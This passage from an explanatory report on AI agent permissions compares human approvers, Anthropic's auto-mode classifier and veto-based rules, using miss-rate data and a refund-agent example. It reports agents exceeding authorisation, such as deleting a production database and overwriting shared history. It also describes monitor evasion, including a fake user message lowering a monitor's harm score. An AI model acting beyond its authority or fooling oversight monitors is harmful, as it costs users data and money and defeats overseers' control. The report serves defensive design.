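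A company can still act on these results without a theory of what the agent intended. Thirty-seven of those 42 sessions came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so a company using either model should rely less on warnings and more on limits the agent can't override. Warnings work much better for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a separate experiment on tests it had usually failed, a note naming the hazard and its consequence reduced harm to 1 of 40 sessions.

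Someone can write such a note only if they already know about the hazard, and nobody at PocketOS did. Keeping the token out of files the agent could read would have worked without that knowledge.

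## Human and automated approval as a condition of access

Some jobs need a dangerous permission, so a company can't always take it away. The usual compromise is to require approval for each use. The approver may be a person or an automated check, and either will sometimes allow an action it should have stopped. An approver's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. If a refund agent attempts 100 bad refunds and its approver misses 20% of them, the shop still pays 20 bad refunds.

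"Allowed with approval" is only as safe as the approver, which, like the agent, has an error profile. Its miss rate may rise over a long session, or it may overlook the same errors as another approver. It can also block acceptable actions, which affects safety too, because users who are interrupted too often tend to turn the check off.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic built auto mode for its coding agent, Claude Code, to replace most requests for human approval with an automated check. Anthropic explained in March 2026 that the mode sorts actions into three tiers.

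| Tier | Actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, and anything the user's own narrow rules allow | Runs without review |
| 2 | Writing or editing files inside the project folder | Runs without review, because the user can check the changes through version control |
| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder | Goes to the classifier |

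The classifier is a language model that decides in two stages whether to block an action. In the first stage, it is told to block when in doubt, and it answers yes or no without reasoning. If it blocks the action, it rereads the same material and reasons before making the final decision. Anthropic measured both stages on real and synthetic actions.

| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
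|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Out of 1,000 ordinary actions, the first stage alone would wrongly block 85, and the full check blocks four. But the full check misses about two and a half times as many real overeager actions. That tradeoff suits a coding agent that takes thousands of small steps. A company that built its own check for a few very harmful actions could reasonably prefer the stricter first stage.

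The 17% figure is uncertain (95% interval roughly 9% to 30%) because it comes from only nine misses. The sample of 52 actions also includes only those that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards. It leaves out errors that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a classifier to detect too.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier could treat the request as consent, although the user never mentioned overwriting anything.

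The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. This prevents the agent from influencing the decision with its explanations, and keeps instructions hidden in a document from reaching the classifier. However, it also leaves the classifier with less information about the target of an action. If an agent tries to cancel a job by number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the number in a search or made it up. A classifier like this would have had no more information than a human approver about what the PocketOS agent was deleting. It might still have stopped that agent earlier, because it is designed to block agents from searching for other credentials after a login error.

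### People and the classifier on the same commands

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct comparison of the classifier with human approvers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

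The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier caught 937 (89%). As Willison pointed out, the classifier would still have allowed the other 11%. The testers missed 86.4%, far more than the one failure in ten that HSE assumes for an operator in a well-designed plant.

People also caught fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but part of the drop may occur because people who click quickly see more requests and so make up more of the later results.

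A company might require both a person and the classifier to approve each command, hoping that each would catch what the other missed. In Anthropic's figures, the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and people blocked 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier caught it | Classifier missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person caught it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person missed it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
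| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 15% of the commands that the classifier caught (137 of 937), but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). Adding human review to the classifier therefore reduces the number of missed commands from 116 to 110. If people's errors had been independent of the classifier's, people would have caught 13.6% of the 116, or about 16, leaving about 100. Adding the classifier to human review reduces the number of missed commands from 910 to 110.

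The likely reason is that some commands look more harmless than others to both people and models. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if all 1,053 commands were separate trials. The gap is less certain if the vendor reused a few commands many times, because two or three of them could then account for most of the 116 misses.

### What the comparison cannot show

The testers worked in an environment the vendor had set up, so their own systems weren't at risk. Someone who could lose their own database might read more carefully. But people who know they are in a study may also pay more attention than usual, so the true rate could be lower or higher than 13.6%.

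The design may also have favoured the classifier, because the classifier compares each action with what the user asked for, and a command swapped in from outside has no connection to the task. An agent's own mistakes, such as deleting branches on the server when the user meant only the local ones, are usually related to its task.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10. Harm rated 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

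These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose six of every 10,000 sessions did serious harm in each mode. If the systems flagged 95 of the 10,000 manual sessions and 250 of the 10,000 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe. These counts are invented, but the systems could easily flag more auto mode sessions if, for example, those sessions run longer.

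The users differ as well. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, where errors are likely to do more damage. The controlled study is much better evidence that the classifier catches more than people do, because in it both judged the same commands.

### An independent test on ambiguous tasks

The classifier did far worse in the first independent test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 operations tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the limits were not. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the tasks involved cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing old build files. The prompts varied in how precisely they named the target, how many objects an action could affect and how risky the environment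 was.

The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Claude Opus, with people checking its work, judged whether the user had authorised each one. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions, with a 95% interval from 73.8% to 87.4%. The published rates and counts give this breakdown:

| Actions | Total | Unauthorised | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 160 | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
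| Edits in the project folder | 93 | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| All | 253 | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% therefore comes from actions the classifier never checked. Auto mode doesn't send it edits in the project folder, on the assumption that they are easy to review and undo, and 51 of the 115 misses were such edits. That assumption is sensible for source code, but less so for a file that controls a running service.

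The 70.3% miss rate counts only actions that the classifier reviewed, so coverage can't explain it. Most of the gap between this rate and Anthropic's probably comes from the choice of tasks. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, so the classifier had to work out exactly how far the user's permission extended. Anthropic had already identified this judgment as the classifier's main weakness. Anthropic's 52 actions, by contrast, were bad enough for someone to refuse or flag them. Ji and colleagues describe the two figures as results from different workloads, not a contradiction.

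A single miss rate also doesn't show which actions the classifier misses, much as average accuracy doesn't show where an agent fails. Machine Heart reports that the miss rate was 94.4% when an action affected a single object and 77.6% when it could affect the widest range. The classifier also blocked more in risky environments, where its false blocks rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. It was right to be stricter where mistakes would do more harm, but a 77.6% miss rate is still very high for actions that affect many things at once.

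Ji and colleagues tested the classifier as it was in spring 2026, and it has changed since. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried synthetic attacks on it, Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings, such as whether the agent is about to send code to a public or private destination. Its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, measured partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. This is progress, but those attacks test something different from a vague request to clean up old branches.

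In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's comparable system caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. They warn against treating it as a guarantee of security. A company that relies on either system needs to measure the system's miss rate on the company's own ambiguous requests, because published miss rates for one classifier range from 5.7% to 81%.

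A company can also make the requests less ambiguous. According to Anthropic's documentation, it can tell the classifier in ordinary language which storage and code repositories to trust and which systems count as production. This helps when the classifier can identify the agent's target but not how important that target is.

### Why people approve almost everything

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% it reported in March. That doesn't prove they are careless, because a perfect approver would approve 99% of requests if 99% were safe. The controlled study does show a problem, since its testers approved clearly dangerous commands.

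*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites research finding that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Automated factories sometimes tried to hold operators' attention by making them keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An approval button has the same weakness, because people can click it without thinking about what they are approving.

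Bainbridge's other irony, which applies even more directly to capable agents, is that a company automates a decision because the machine makes it better or faster than a person, and then asks a person to check the machine. The person can't follow every decision in real time, so they can only judge whether the outcome seems acceptable. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that these problems persisted three decades later, although the technology had become faster and more reliable.

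An approver has one advantage over Bainbridge's operators, because the action can't proceed until the approver answers. But the volume of work makes it hard to use that time well. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

Many users stop reviewing altogether. Anthropic found that by June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. Another 43% of users of its command-line version had created rules that in practice let the agent run almost any code. In the incident reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases in which agents misused files, and in 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval. Without a classifier, even an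 imperfect one, such users would realistically have no approver.

A long run of approvals is poor evidence that an agent deserves wider access. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that people may repeatedly approve requests out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving, rather than growing trust.

### What the approver sees

Even an attentive person can't judge a request that leaves out the consequences of approving it. A request to run a script shows the script's name but not what the script will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in real products show a raw command on one line, which is the least informative format for the user.

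*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more information helps people judge an agent's requests. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent copies individual invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the auditor that file. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so nothing in the final request looks wrong. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four designs.

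| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

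People clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more information. It is less certain that organising the information around the consequence helped, because the 95% interval for the difference between the last two designs includes zero. With either design, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests when the violation depended on a chain of several steps.

All of these miss rates probably understate how often people approve unsafe requests in everyday work. Every other request the volunteers saw was unsafe, which gave them good reason to stay alert, while a real user may see hundreds of safe requests between unsafe ones. With only a short description, the volunteers approved 55% of unsafe requests, compared with 86% for the testers in Anthropic's study. The studies used different people and tasks, so the rarity of unsafe requests may explain only part of that gap.

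Automated checks could help by reserving people's attention for a few decisions. Trębacz and colleagues give an example of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, of which 9,280 stay inside a sandbox and need no approval. Manual approval would interrupt the user for each of the other 720. Auto-review approves 713 of them and rejects seven. The agent finds another way in four of those seven cases and asks the user about the other three. At 33 seconds per request, the time people took with the best design above, reviewing 720 requests would take more than six and a half hours, while reviewing three would take under two minutes. Nobody in Anthropic's study had so few requests to review, so its 13.6% may understate what people can do when they see only a few a day.

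### Approving plans

Another way to ask less often is to have the user approve a whole plan. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests they read plans much more closely. However, a user may reject a safe plan because they want a different design, so the 39% can't be converted into a miss rate.

People who read a plan closely may still defer to the agent that wrote it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists analyse data with an AI agent. On each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when chance would give 50%. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. Because both options were defensible,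 the experiment doesn't measure how often people accept a bad plan, but it suggests that a plan's author strongly influences its reviewer.

A plan also covers only what the agent expects to do. A plan for the PocketOS agent's routine task would be very unlikely to include deleting the production database. Approving a plan helps catch a wrong approach early, but to catch departures from the plan, software has to compare each later action with it and require new approval when they differ.

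### When approval is enough

The expected loss from dangerous actions that need approval is:

Expected loss = attempts × miss rate × loss per miss

Refund agent B tries to send $500,000 to the wrong account about once a month. If its approver missed 11% of such attempts, the miss rate of the classifier in Anthropic's study, the expected loss would be $55,000 a month. At the testers' miss rate of 86%, it would be about $432,000. A $500 cap limits the loss to $500 even if no one notices the error.

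To do as well as the cap, an approver could miss at most 1 in 1,000 of these attempts. The best result Trębacz and colleagues report, a 0.7% miss rate on some kinds of synthetic prompt injection, is seven times that limit. By the rule of three, showing that an approver meets this standard would take about 3,000 dangerous actions without a miss, and Anthropic had only 52 real ones to test with.

Approval makes more sense when a cap can't separate good actions from bad ones, as with refunds above $500, some of which are legitimate. Suppose the shop sets a second cap at $2,000 and gets 20 requests a month for refunds between the two caps, one of them wrong. Staff have time to compare each request with the original order. If they miss 24% of the wrong ones, the expected loss is at most $480 a month. Approval is worthwhile here because the second cap limits the loss to an affordable $2,000 a month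 even if staff miss every wrong request.

An automated check suits frequent actions that are easy to undo, such as changes to a test system. Fatigue doesn't affect it, and a user can repair most of what it misses. A person who rechecks everything the classifier has allowed adds very little (6 extra catches in 116). That person's time is better spent reviewing a few kinds of action that the company has chosen in advance, with each approval request stating the consequence and whether anyone can undo it.

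Anthropic's Claude Code already supports this division. A company can write "ask" rules, which require a person's approval even in auto mode, and "deny" rules, which block an action before it reaches the classifier. Neither the user nor the classifier can override deny rules in the company's central settings.

Denial is the right setting when a single miss would do unacceptable damage that no cap, delay or backup can reduce. An agent that maintains a customer database rarely needs to erase both the database and its backups, so a company can deny that action and have an employee do it when necessary. This usually causes only a short delay. Bainbridge similarly recommended that industrial plants shut down automatically wherever that is simple and cheap. For failures too fast for a person to handle, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences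 of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

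## Scores, floors and vetoes in permission rules

Testing an agent and its approvers gives a company several measurements, but each permission needs a single decision. Suppose the shop scores its refund agent from 0 to 1 on severity, rarity of severe failures, correlation and manipulability, where 1 is safest, and grants access if the average is at least 0.7. The agent gets 1 on the first three and 0 on manipulability, because any customer can talk it into paying a different account. Its average is 0.75, so it gets access.

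This rule is *compensatory* because a high score on one measurement can offset a low score on another. A *non-compensatory* rule requires the agent to meet a floor on every measurement, so each floor works as a veto. With floors of 0.5, the same agent fails because of its manipulability score, however high its other scores are.

Many decisions mix the two. Onishi (2018) describes an American medical licensing exam that required candidates to pass clinical work, communication and spoken English separately, but combined the marks for examining patients and writing notes within the clinical part. Computer access control has long used vetoes. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) cites the "deny-overrides" rule in XACML, a standard language for access rules, under which one refusal outweighs any number of approvals.

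### A score and a set of checks on the same actions

Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, tested both kinds of rule on a coding agent's proposed file changes. The non-compensatory rule is:

Allow if the next step is "act" and *g*₁ = 1 and *g*₂ = 1 and … and *g*ₙ = 1

Each *g* is a required check that equals 1 if the action passes. An unknown result counts as a failure. The condition about the next step is there because the software around the agent may do something else, such as retry or ask a person.

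The compensatory rule is:

Allow if *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*m*ₙ < *τ*

Here each *m* is a warning signal, each *w* is its weight, and *τ* is the threshold at which the system refuses.

Both rules used signals from three detectors, which looked for files outside the permitted area, passwords and other secrets, and changes that weaken the project's tests. Each detector returned 1 if it found something and 0 if not. Zabolotnii constructed 174 cases, 87 with a planted fault and 87 that were similar but harmless. The correct decision was to block 63 of the faulty changes and send the other 24 to a person.

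The weights (0.45, 0.30 and 0.25) and the threshold of 0.6 came from an introductory example in a software vendor's documentation. The score allowed 56 of the 63 changes it should have blocked and all 24 that needed review. No single weight reaches 0.6, so one detector could not block a change on its own. A change that contained a password, for example, scored 0.30 and went ahead. The seven changes that the score blocked had each set off two detectors.

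The required checks allowed none of the 87 faulty changes and refused two harmless ones. That result overstates how well the checks work, because Zabolotnii had improved the detectors after a first run in which the checks allowed seven of the 24 changes that needed review. The comparison with the score also depends heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.05, the score led to the same decision as the checks in all 174 cases, including the two wrong refusals.

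### Why the smallest weight matters

Zabolotnii proves that the two rules agree on every case exactly when the refusal threshold is no greater than the smallest weight. The proof is short with the weights 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25:

1. If no detector fires, the score is 0. That is below any positive threshold, so both rules allow the action.
2. Suppose the threshold is 0.25 or lower. If any detector fires, the score is at least 0.25, so both rules refuse. Together with step 1, this covers every case.
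3. Suppose the threshold is higher, say 0.26. An action that sets off only the third detector scores 0.25. The score allows it and the checks refuse it, so the rules disagree.

The same steps work for any number of positive weights. Step 3 requires a case in which the detector with the smallest weight fires alone. If the third detector only ever fired alongside another one, the threshold could rise to 0.30 before the rules disagreed. Zabolotnii tried six orderings of the weights at 19 thresholds each. Of these 114 combinations, 30 matched the checks in every case, all with thresholds of 0.25 or lower.

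A weighted score can guarantee a veto without any change to its formula if the threshold is strict enough. With three checks worth one point each and a pass mark of 2.5, one failed check leaves at most two points, so every check has a veto. Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, makes a common overstatement in arguing that no choice of weights can guarantee a veto unless the score becomes a system of hard constraints. Besanson withdrew a similar claim after a reviewer found the three-check counterexample. A company that already uses a score can keep it, provided that one serious failure is always enough to block the action.

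The proof does not cover detectors that return probabilities. Suppose the checks refuse an action if any probability reaches 0.5, and the score refuses it at 0.25. If the third detector returns 0.8 and the other two return 0, the score is only 0.20, so it allows an action that the checks refuse. If all three detectors return 0.3, the score is 0.30, so it refuses an action that the checks allow. Three weak warnings together may well deserve attention, so it is sensible to keep the floors and also use a score to send such cases to a person.

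Relying on one score also means an attacker only has to lower that score. Zabolotnii cites a METR test in which a monitoring model held back any action it scored at 3 or more out of 10. A fake user message lowered the average score of a harmful action from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the score fell below 3. A required check would have the same weakness if it relied on a model that read the same message.

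### Faults that no check detects

Zabolotnii then had OpenAI's Codex write 124 new cases without seeing the detectors' code, the earlier cases or any results. Of the 79 faulty changes in this set, the required checks allowed 35. The score with the low threshold allowed the same 35, and the score with the vendor's settings allowed 78.

Of the 35, 19 are debatable. Two came from a flaw in the test setup, 11 contained dummy passwords that the detector ignores on purpose, and six were of a kind that the detectors were never meant to catch. After allowing for these, the checks let through 16 of 62 faulty changes, or 26% (95% interval 17% to 38%). The 16 included passwords split across several lines and settings that silently switched off whole groups of tests.

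Choosing between a score and floors matters less than having the right measurements, because neither rule can refuse an action that every detector reports as fine. Besanson likewise says that combined checks in general detect only the faults that at least one of them detects. If none of the shop's checks covers the type of product, no way of combining them will stop an agent that mishandles every gift card.

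Checks must also be applied to the final form of an action. Besanson simulated a purchasing system in which one check replaces a wrong price with the correct one. The correction can push an order above a spending limit that the system has already checked. In a scenario designed to cause this, the system placed 239 of 10,164 orders in breach of the limit when it ran each check only once. Running every check again after the correction fixed the problem.

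Approvals can go out of date in the same way. Zabolotnii wrote 18 sequences of events to test this. A version of the rule that kept old checks and approvals valid after a change handled only 13 correctly. If staff approve a refund of $54.04 and the agent then changes it to $540.40, the payment system should require a new approval.

### Keeping risk within trust

The safety margin that Shi and colleagues propose, trust divided by risk, is neither a weighted sum nor a list of floors. With a threshold of 1 for acting alone, an action's risk must stay within the trust that the system has established. Shi and colleagues build the two quantities differently:

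Trust = source × certainty × consistency × tool × expected output

Risk = the largest of confidentiality, irreversibility and scope

Every factor runs from 0 to 1. The first three describe where the information the agent has read came from, how sure the model is of it, and whether repeated reasoning gives the same answer. The other two describe how trustworthy the tool is and how safe its output will be to read. Risk measures how much damage the action could do, not how likely that damage is. It depends on the worst of its three parts, so an irreversible payment remains high-risk even if it reveals nothing and affects one person.

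Multiplying the trust factors sets a floor for each one. A product of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed the smallest of them, so if an action has a risk of 0.6, every trust factor must be at least 0.6. Unlike a fixed floor, this one rises with the risk. The rule is also stricter than a separate floor of 0.6 for each factor. For example, five factors of 0.9 multiply to 0.59, so the action fails although no single factor is weak.

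In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a web advertisement contains a hidden instruction for an agent to transfer money. They score the source 0.1, certainty 0.9 and the plan 0.3, and trust is the product, 0.027. The risk is 1 and the threshold is 1.5, so the system stops and prompts the user to confirm. That is the right response, but the trust score could not have changed it. Trust can never exceed 1, so a transfer with a risk of 1 would fail even if the user had asked for it directly.

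Their other example, a phone agent that taps the screen too fast while buying tickets, has the same problem. With a risk of 0.9, even full trust would give a ratio of only 1.11, below the threshold of 1.2. Shi and colleagues chose these numbers by hand, and a company that wants confirmation for every transfer can write that rule directly.

### A permission table for the refund agent

The shop can apply floors without putting a number on trust. In the illustration below, all the figures and test results are invented. The agent may take an action without approval only if the action meets four floors:

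- Severity: one failure costs at most $500, or staff can fully undo it.
- Rarity: severe errors that testing has not revealed add at most $1 per action to the expected loss, using the bound 3*L*/*n*.
- Correlation: if every copy fails at once, the loss stops at $15,000 until a person looks.
- Manipulability: nothing a customer writes can direct the action at someone else's money or data.

If an action falls below a floor, the shop first tries to narrow the permission until the action meets it. If that fails, staff must approve each use, as long as they can judge the request and the shop can tolerate the errors they miss. Otherwise, the shop denies the action.

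*Illustration: permissions for a refund agent*

| Action | Severity | Evidence on rarity | Correlation | Manipulability | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order | Exposes one customer's details | 5,000 clean trials | Each copy sees only its own customer's orders | A code sent to the customer's email stops impostors | Grant, for the identified customer |
| Mark an order "return requested" | Staff can undo it | 1,500 clean trials | Copies may repeat an error, but staff can undo them all | Affects only the customer's own order | Grant, up to 20 an hour |
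| Refund up to $500 to the original card | $500 | 1,500 clean trials | All copies together stop at $15,000 an hour | The customer may lie but can't change the card | Grant, with both caps |
| Refund $500 to $2,000 to the original card | $2,000 | 1,500 clean trials, which is too few | Same hourly cap | Lying pays better | Staff approval |
| Refund up to $500 to another account | $500, rarely recoverable | 1,500 clean trials | Same hourly cap | The customer chooses the account | Deny |
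| Email the customer | Nobody can recall it | 1,500 clean trials | Copies may repeat an error | Free text could carry a fraudulent link | Grant, for fixed templates sent to the address on file |
| Delete a customer's record | May be permanent | No trials | Copies could delete many records | A false request could trigger it | Deny |
| Change access or start other agents | No clear limit | No trials | Could affect every copy | Could give an attacker lasting access | Deny |

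For refunds to the original card, the 1,500 clean trials are just enough to support permission for amounts up to $500, but not up to $2,000. In the higher band, the bound on unseen losses is $4 per refund, and the shop would need 6,000 clean trials to bring it down to $1. Until then, staff approval is a reasonable substitute.

Refunds to another account meet three of the four floors, so an average would probably let them through, as it did for the agent at the start of this section. A lower cap wouldn't help, because the customer would still choose the account. Staff approval wouldn't help much either, because nothing in the conversation shows who owns the account. A customer whose card has expired would have to contact staff, who can check their identity in other ways.

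Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists payments, deletions and messages as irreversible actions. The table gives them different permissions because a cap can limit a payment and a template can limit an email, but neither makes a deletion recoverable. If the shop kept deleted records for 30 days, deletion could move to the same row as returns.

Software has to apply the rows in a fixed order. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order in which the software checks deny rules first and allow rules second, then sends any action that matches neither to a person. An unlisted action, such as issuing store credit, therefore waits for staff.

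### What floors cost

Every extra floor is another chance to reject a safe agent. If five tests each wrongly fail 5% of safe agents, and their errors are independent, about 23% of safe agents will fail at least one. Medical exams have this problem too. Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, studied an exam with three parts that students had to pass separately. Each part had a reliability above 0.75, but agreement between the overall result and students' true competence was only κ = 0.49. When every part can fail a candidate, the least reliable part strongly affects the result.

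Onishi reports that a four-part Japanese exam has a reliability of 0.33 when candidates must pass every part and 0.86 when their marks are combined. The two figures come from different statistics, so the gap may be misleading. But both studies suggest the shop should make a test more reliable before using it as a floor.

Allowing retries makes a floor less strict and can defeat its purpose. Möltner and colleagues estimated that with two retakes of each part, about half of the students who lacked the required knowledge would still pass. An unsafe agent with a 20% chance of passing a safety test by luck has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. A developer who reruns a failed test should therefore report every attempt.

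Another compromise comes from clinical exams in which candidates move between practical stations. *Conjunctive standards in OSCEs* reports that many institutions require both an overall pass mark and a minimum number of stations passed. This rule works when one bad station is tolerable. It would suit testing how well a refund agent handles different kinds of product, but not how easily it can be manipulated, since an attacker needs only one weakness.

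Refusing an action can also do harm. Zabolotnii warns that a system that blocks whenever it is in doubt can delay medical care or deny people a service, and the study did not measure those costs. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) gives a formula for when stepping in does more harm than good. If intervention rescues a share *r* of the runs that would have failed and spoils a share *d* of those that would have succeeded, it helps only when the agent's failure rate is above:

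*d* / (*r* + *d*)

Suppose intervention rescues 30% of failing runs and spoils 10% of good ones. It then rescues more runs than it spoils only if the agent fails more than 25% of the time. If the agent fails on 100 of 1,000 refunds, intervention rescues 30 of those and spoils 90 of the other 900.

This formula gives every failure the same weight, as average accuracy does. If each failure costs $500 and each spoiled refund costs $5 of staff time, intervention saves $15,000 and costs $450. Intervention would be worthwhile at any failure rate above about 0.3%. But for refunds of a few dollars, the original formula is roughly right, and a strict floor would probably do more harm than the errors it prevents.

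A refusal does less harm if someone else can deal with the request quickly. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends a time limit on each approval, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default. For a refund, the default could be to tell the customer that staff will reply the next day.

Setting a floor takes judgment, since a $501 refund is hardly more dangerous than a $500 one. Exam designers accept the same about pass marks, which *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods 1* (2025) calls "inherently judgmental". A weighted score usually takes more judgment, because someone must choose the weights as well as the threshold. A shop owner can say whether the business could afford to lose $500, but would struggle to say whether manipulability deserves a weight of 0.25 or 0.30.

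### Where a cost-benefit rule does better

A floor treats a $20 refund and a $499 refund alike, although a mistake in the second costs 25 times as much. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, propose comparing the possible checks for each action and choosing the one with the lowest total cost:

Total cost = share of failures missed × probability of failure × harm + cost of the check

Suppose a staff check costs $3 and misses 24% of errors. A $20 refund with a 1% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of $0.20, so the shop should pay it without a check. A $1,500 refund with a 5% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of $75. A check reduces that to $18, or $21 including its cost, so staff should check it.

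Zhang and colleagues simulated runs of 20 actions and gave each rule the same computing budget. When the system checked the actions it was least sure about, 14.75% of runs included a seriously harmful failure. Their cost-benefit rule reduced this to 7.02%. A simpler rule, which ranked actions by probability times harm, did slightly better at 5.82%. However, it sent 12.6% of all actions to a person, compared with 8.7% under the cost-benefit rule.

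A fixed limit on the total risk an agent could take in one run raised the share of harmful runs to 11.82%. Once an agent had reached its limit, the system used its checks on low-risk actions late in the run. This is good evidence that a rigid limit can waste checks, at least in a simulation.

The simulation's main weakness is its assumption that human approval leaves only 4% of failures in place. In Anthropic's study, testers missed 86% of dangerous commands. With approvers like those, a rule that relies on approval for irreversible actions would prevent far less harm. Zhang and colleagues' rule also contains hard limits, because it never sends an irreversible action to a sandbox. When they stopped matching checks to reversibility and allowed only one kind of check, the share of harmful runs rose to 15.53%.

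For minor actions, cost-benefit reasoning can justify checking only a sample. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an agent whose expected harm per action is a third of the cost of a review. If errors don't affect later actions, the cheapest policy is to review nothing. If unreviewed errors lead to further errors, reviewing about a fifth of the actions can be cheapest.

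These calculations need a probability of failure, but the shop doesn't have a good estimate for rare, severe failures. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) handles this by combining the two approaches, so that an agent goes ahead only if the expected loss is low enough and the chance of a large loss is under a limit. Suppose an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10,000, and a staff check costs $15. The expected loss is $10, so cost-benefit alone favours going ahead. A rule that allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing over $500 would stop the action.

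The second condition still relies on an estimated probability, while a cap in the payment system does not. The shop could therefore keep the caps and denials in its table fixed and use the cost-benefit rule only to choose which refunds under $500 to send to staff for checking.

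## Widening and withdrawing access in stages

The shop's permission table reflects what the shop knew when it set the limits. As the agent handles more refunds, the shop learns more about how the agent fails and may want to loosen some limits and tighten others. Under staged autonomy, an agent starts with little access, gains more as evidence of good performance accumulates, and loses access when evidence of bad performance appears. Hospitals have long managed trainee doctors' autonomy this way.

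### Trust granted task by task

In 2005 Olle ten Cate, a Dutch specialist in medical education, proposed dividing doctors' work into "entrustable professional activities", such as leading a ward round, which a supervisor can hand over one at a time. *Defining activities in neurovascular microsurgery training* distinguishes these pieces of work from competencies, which are qualities of the person. A trainee might examine patients alone but still need a senior surgeon in the room to operate.

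For each activity, the supervisor chooses one of five levels of supervision. The right-hand column below is an interpretation, not part of the medical scale.

| Level | What the trainee may do | Possible equivalent for a refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch | Read requests that staff handle |
| 2 | Do it with a supervisor present | Propose refunds, each of which needs approval |
| 3 | Do it with a supervisor quickly available | Pay refunds and ask staff about unclear ones |
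| 4 | Do it with supervision from a distance or afterwards | Pay refunds, which staff audit later |
| 5 | Supervise more junior colleagues | Check other agents' refunds |

The written description of an activity covers more than the task. The description in *Developing an entrustable professional activity for providing health education and consultation*, an occupational therapy paper, also includes the activity's limits, the risks if the trainee fails, the evidence for the decision and an expiry date.

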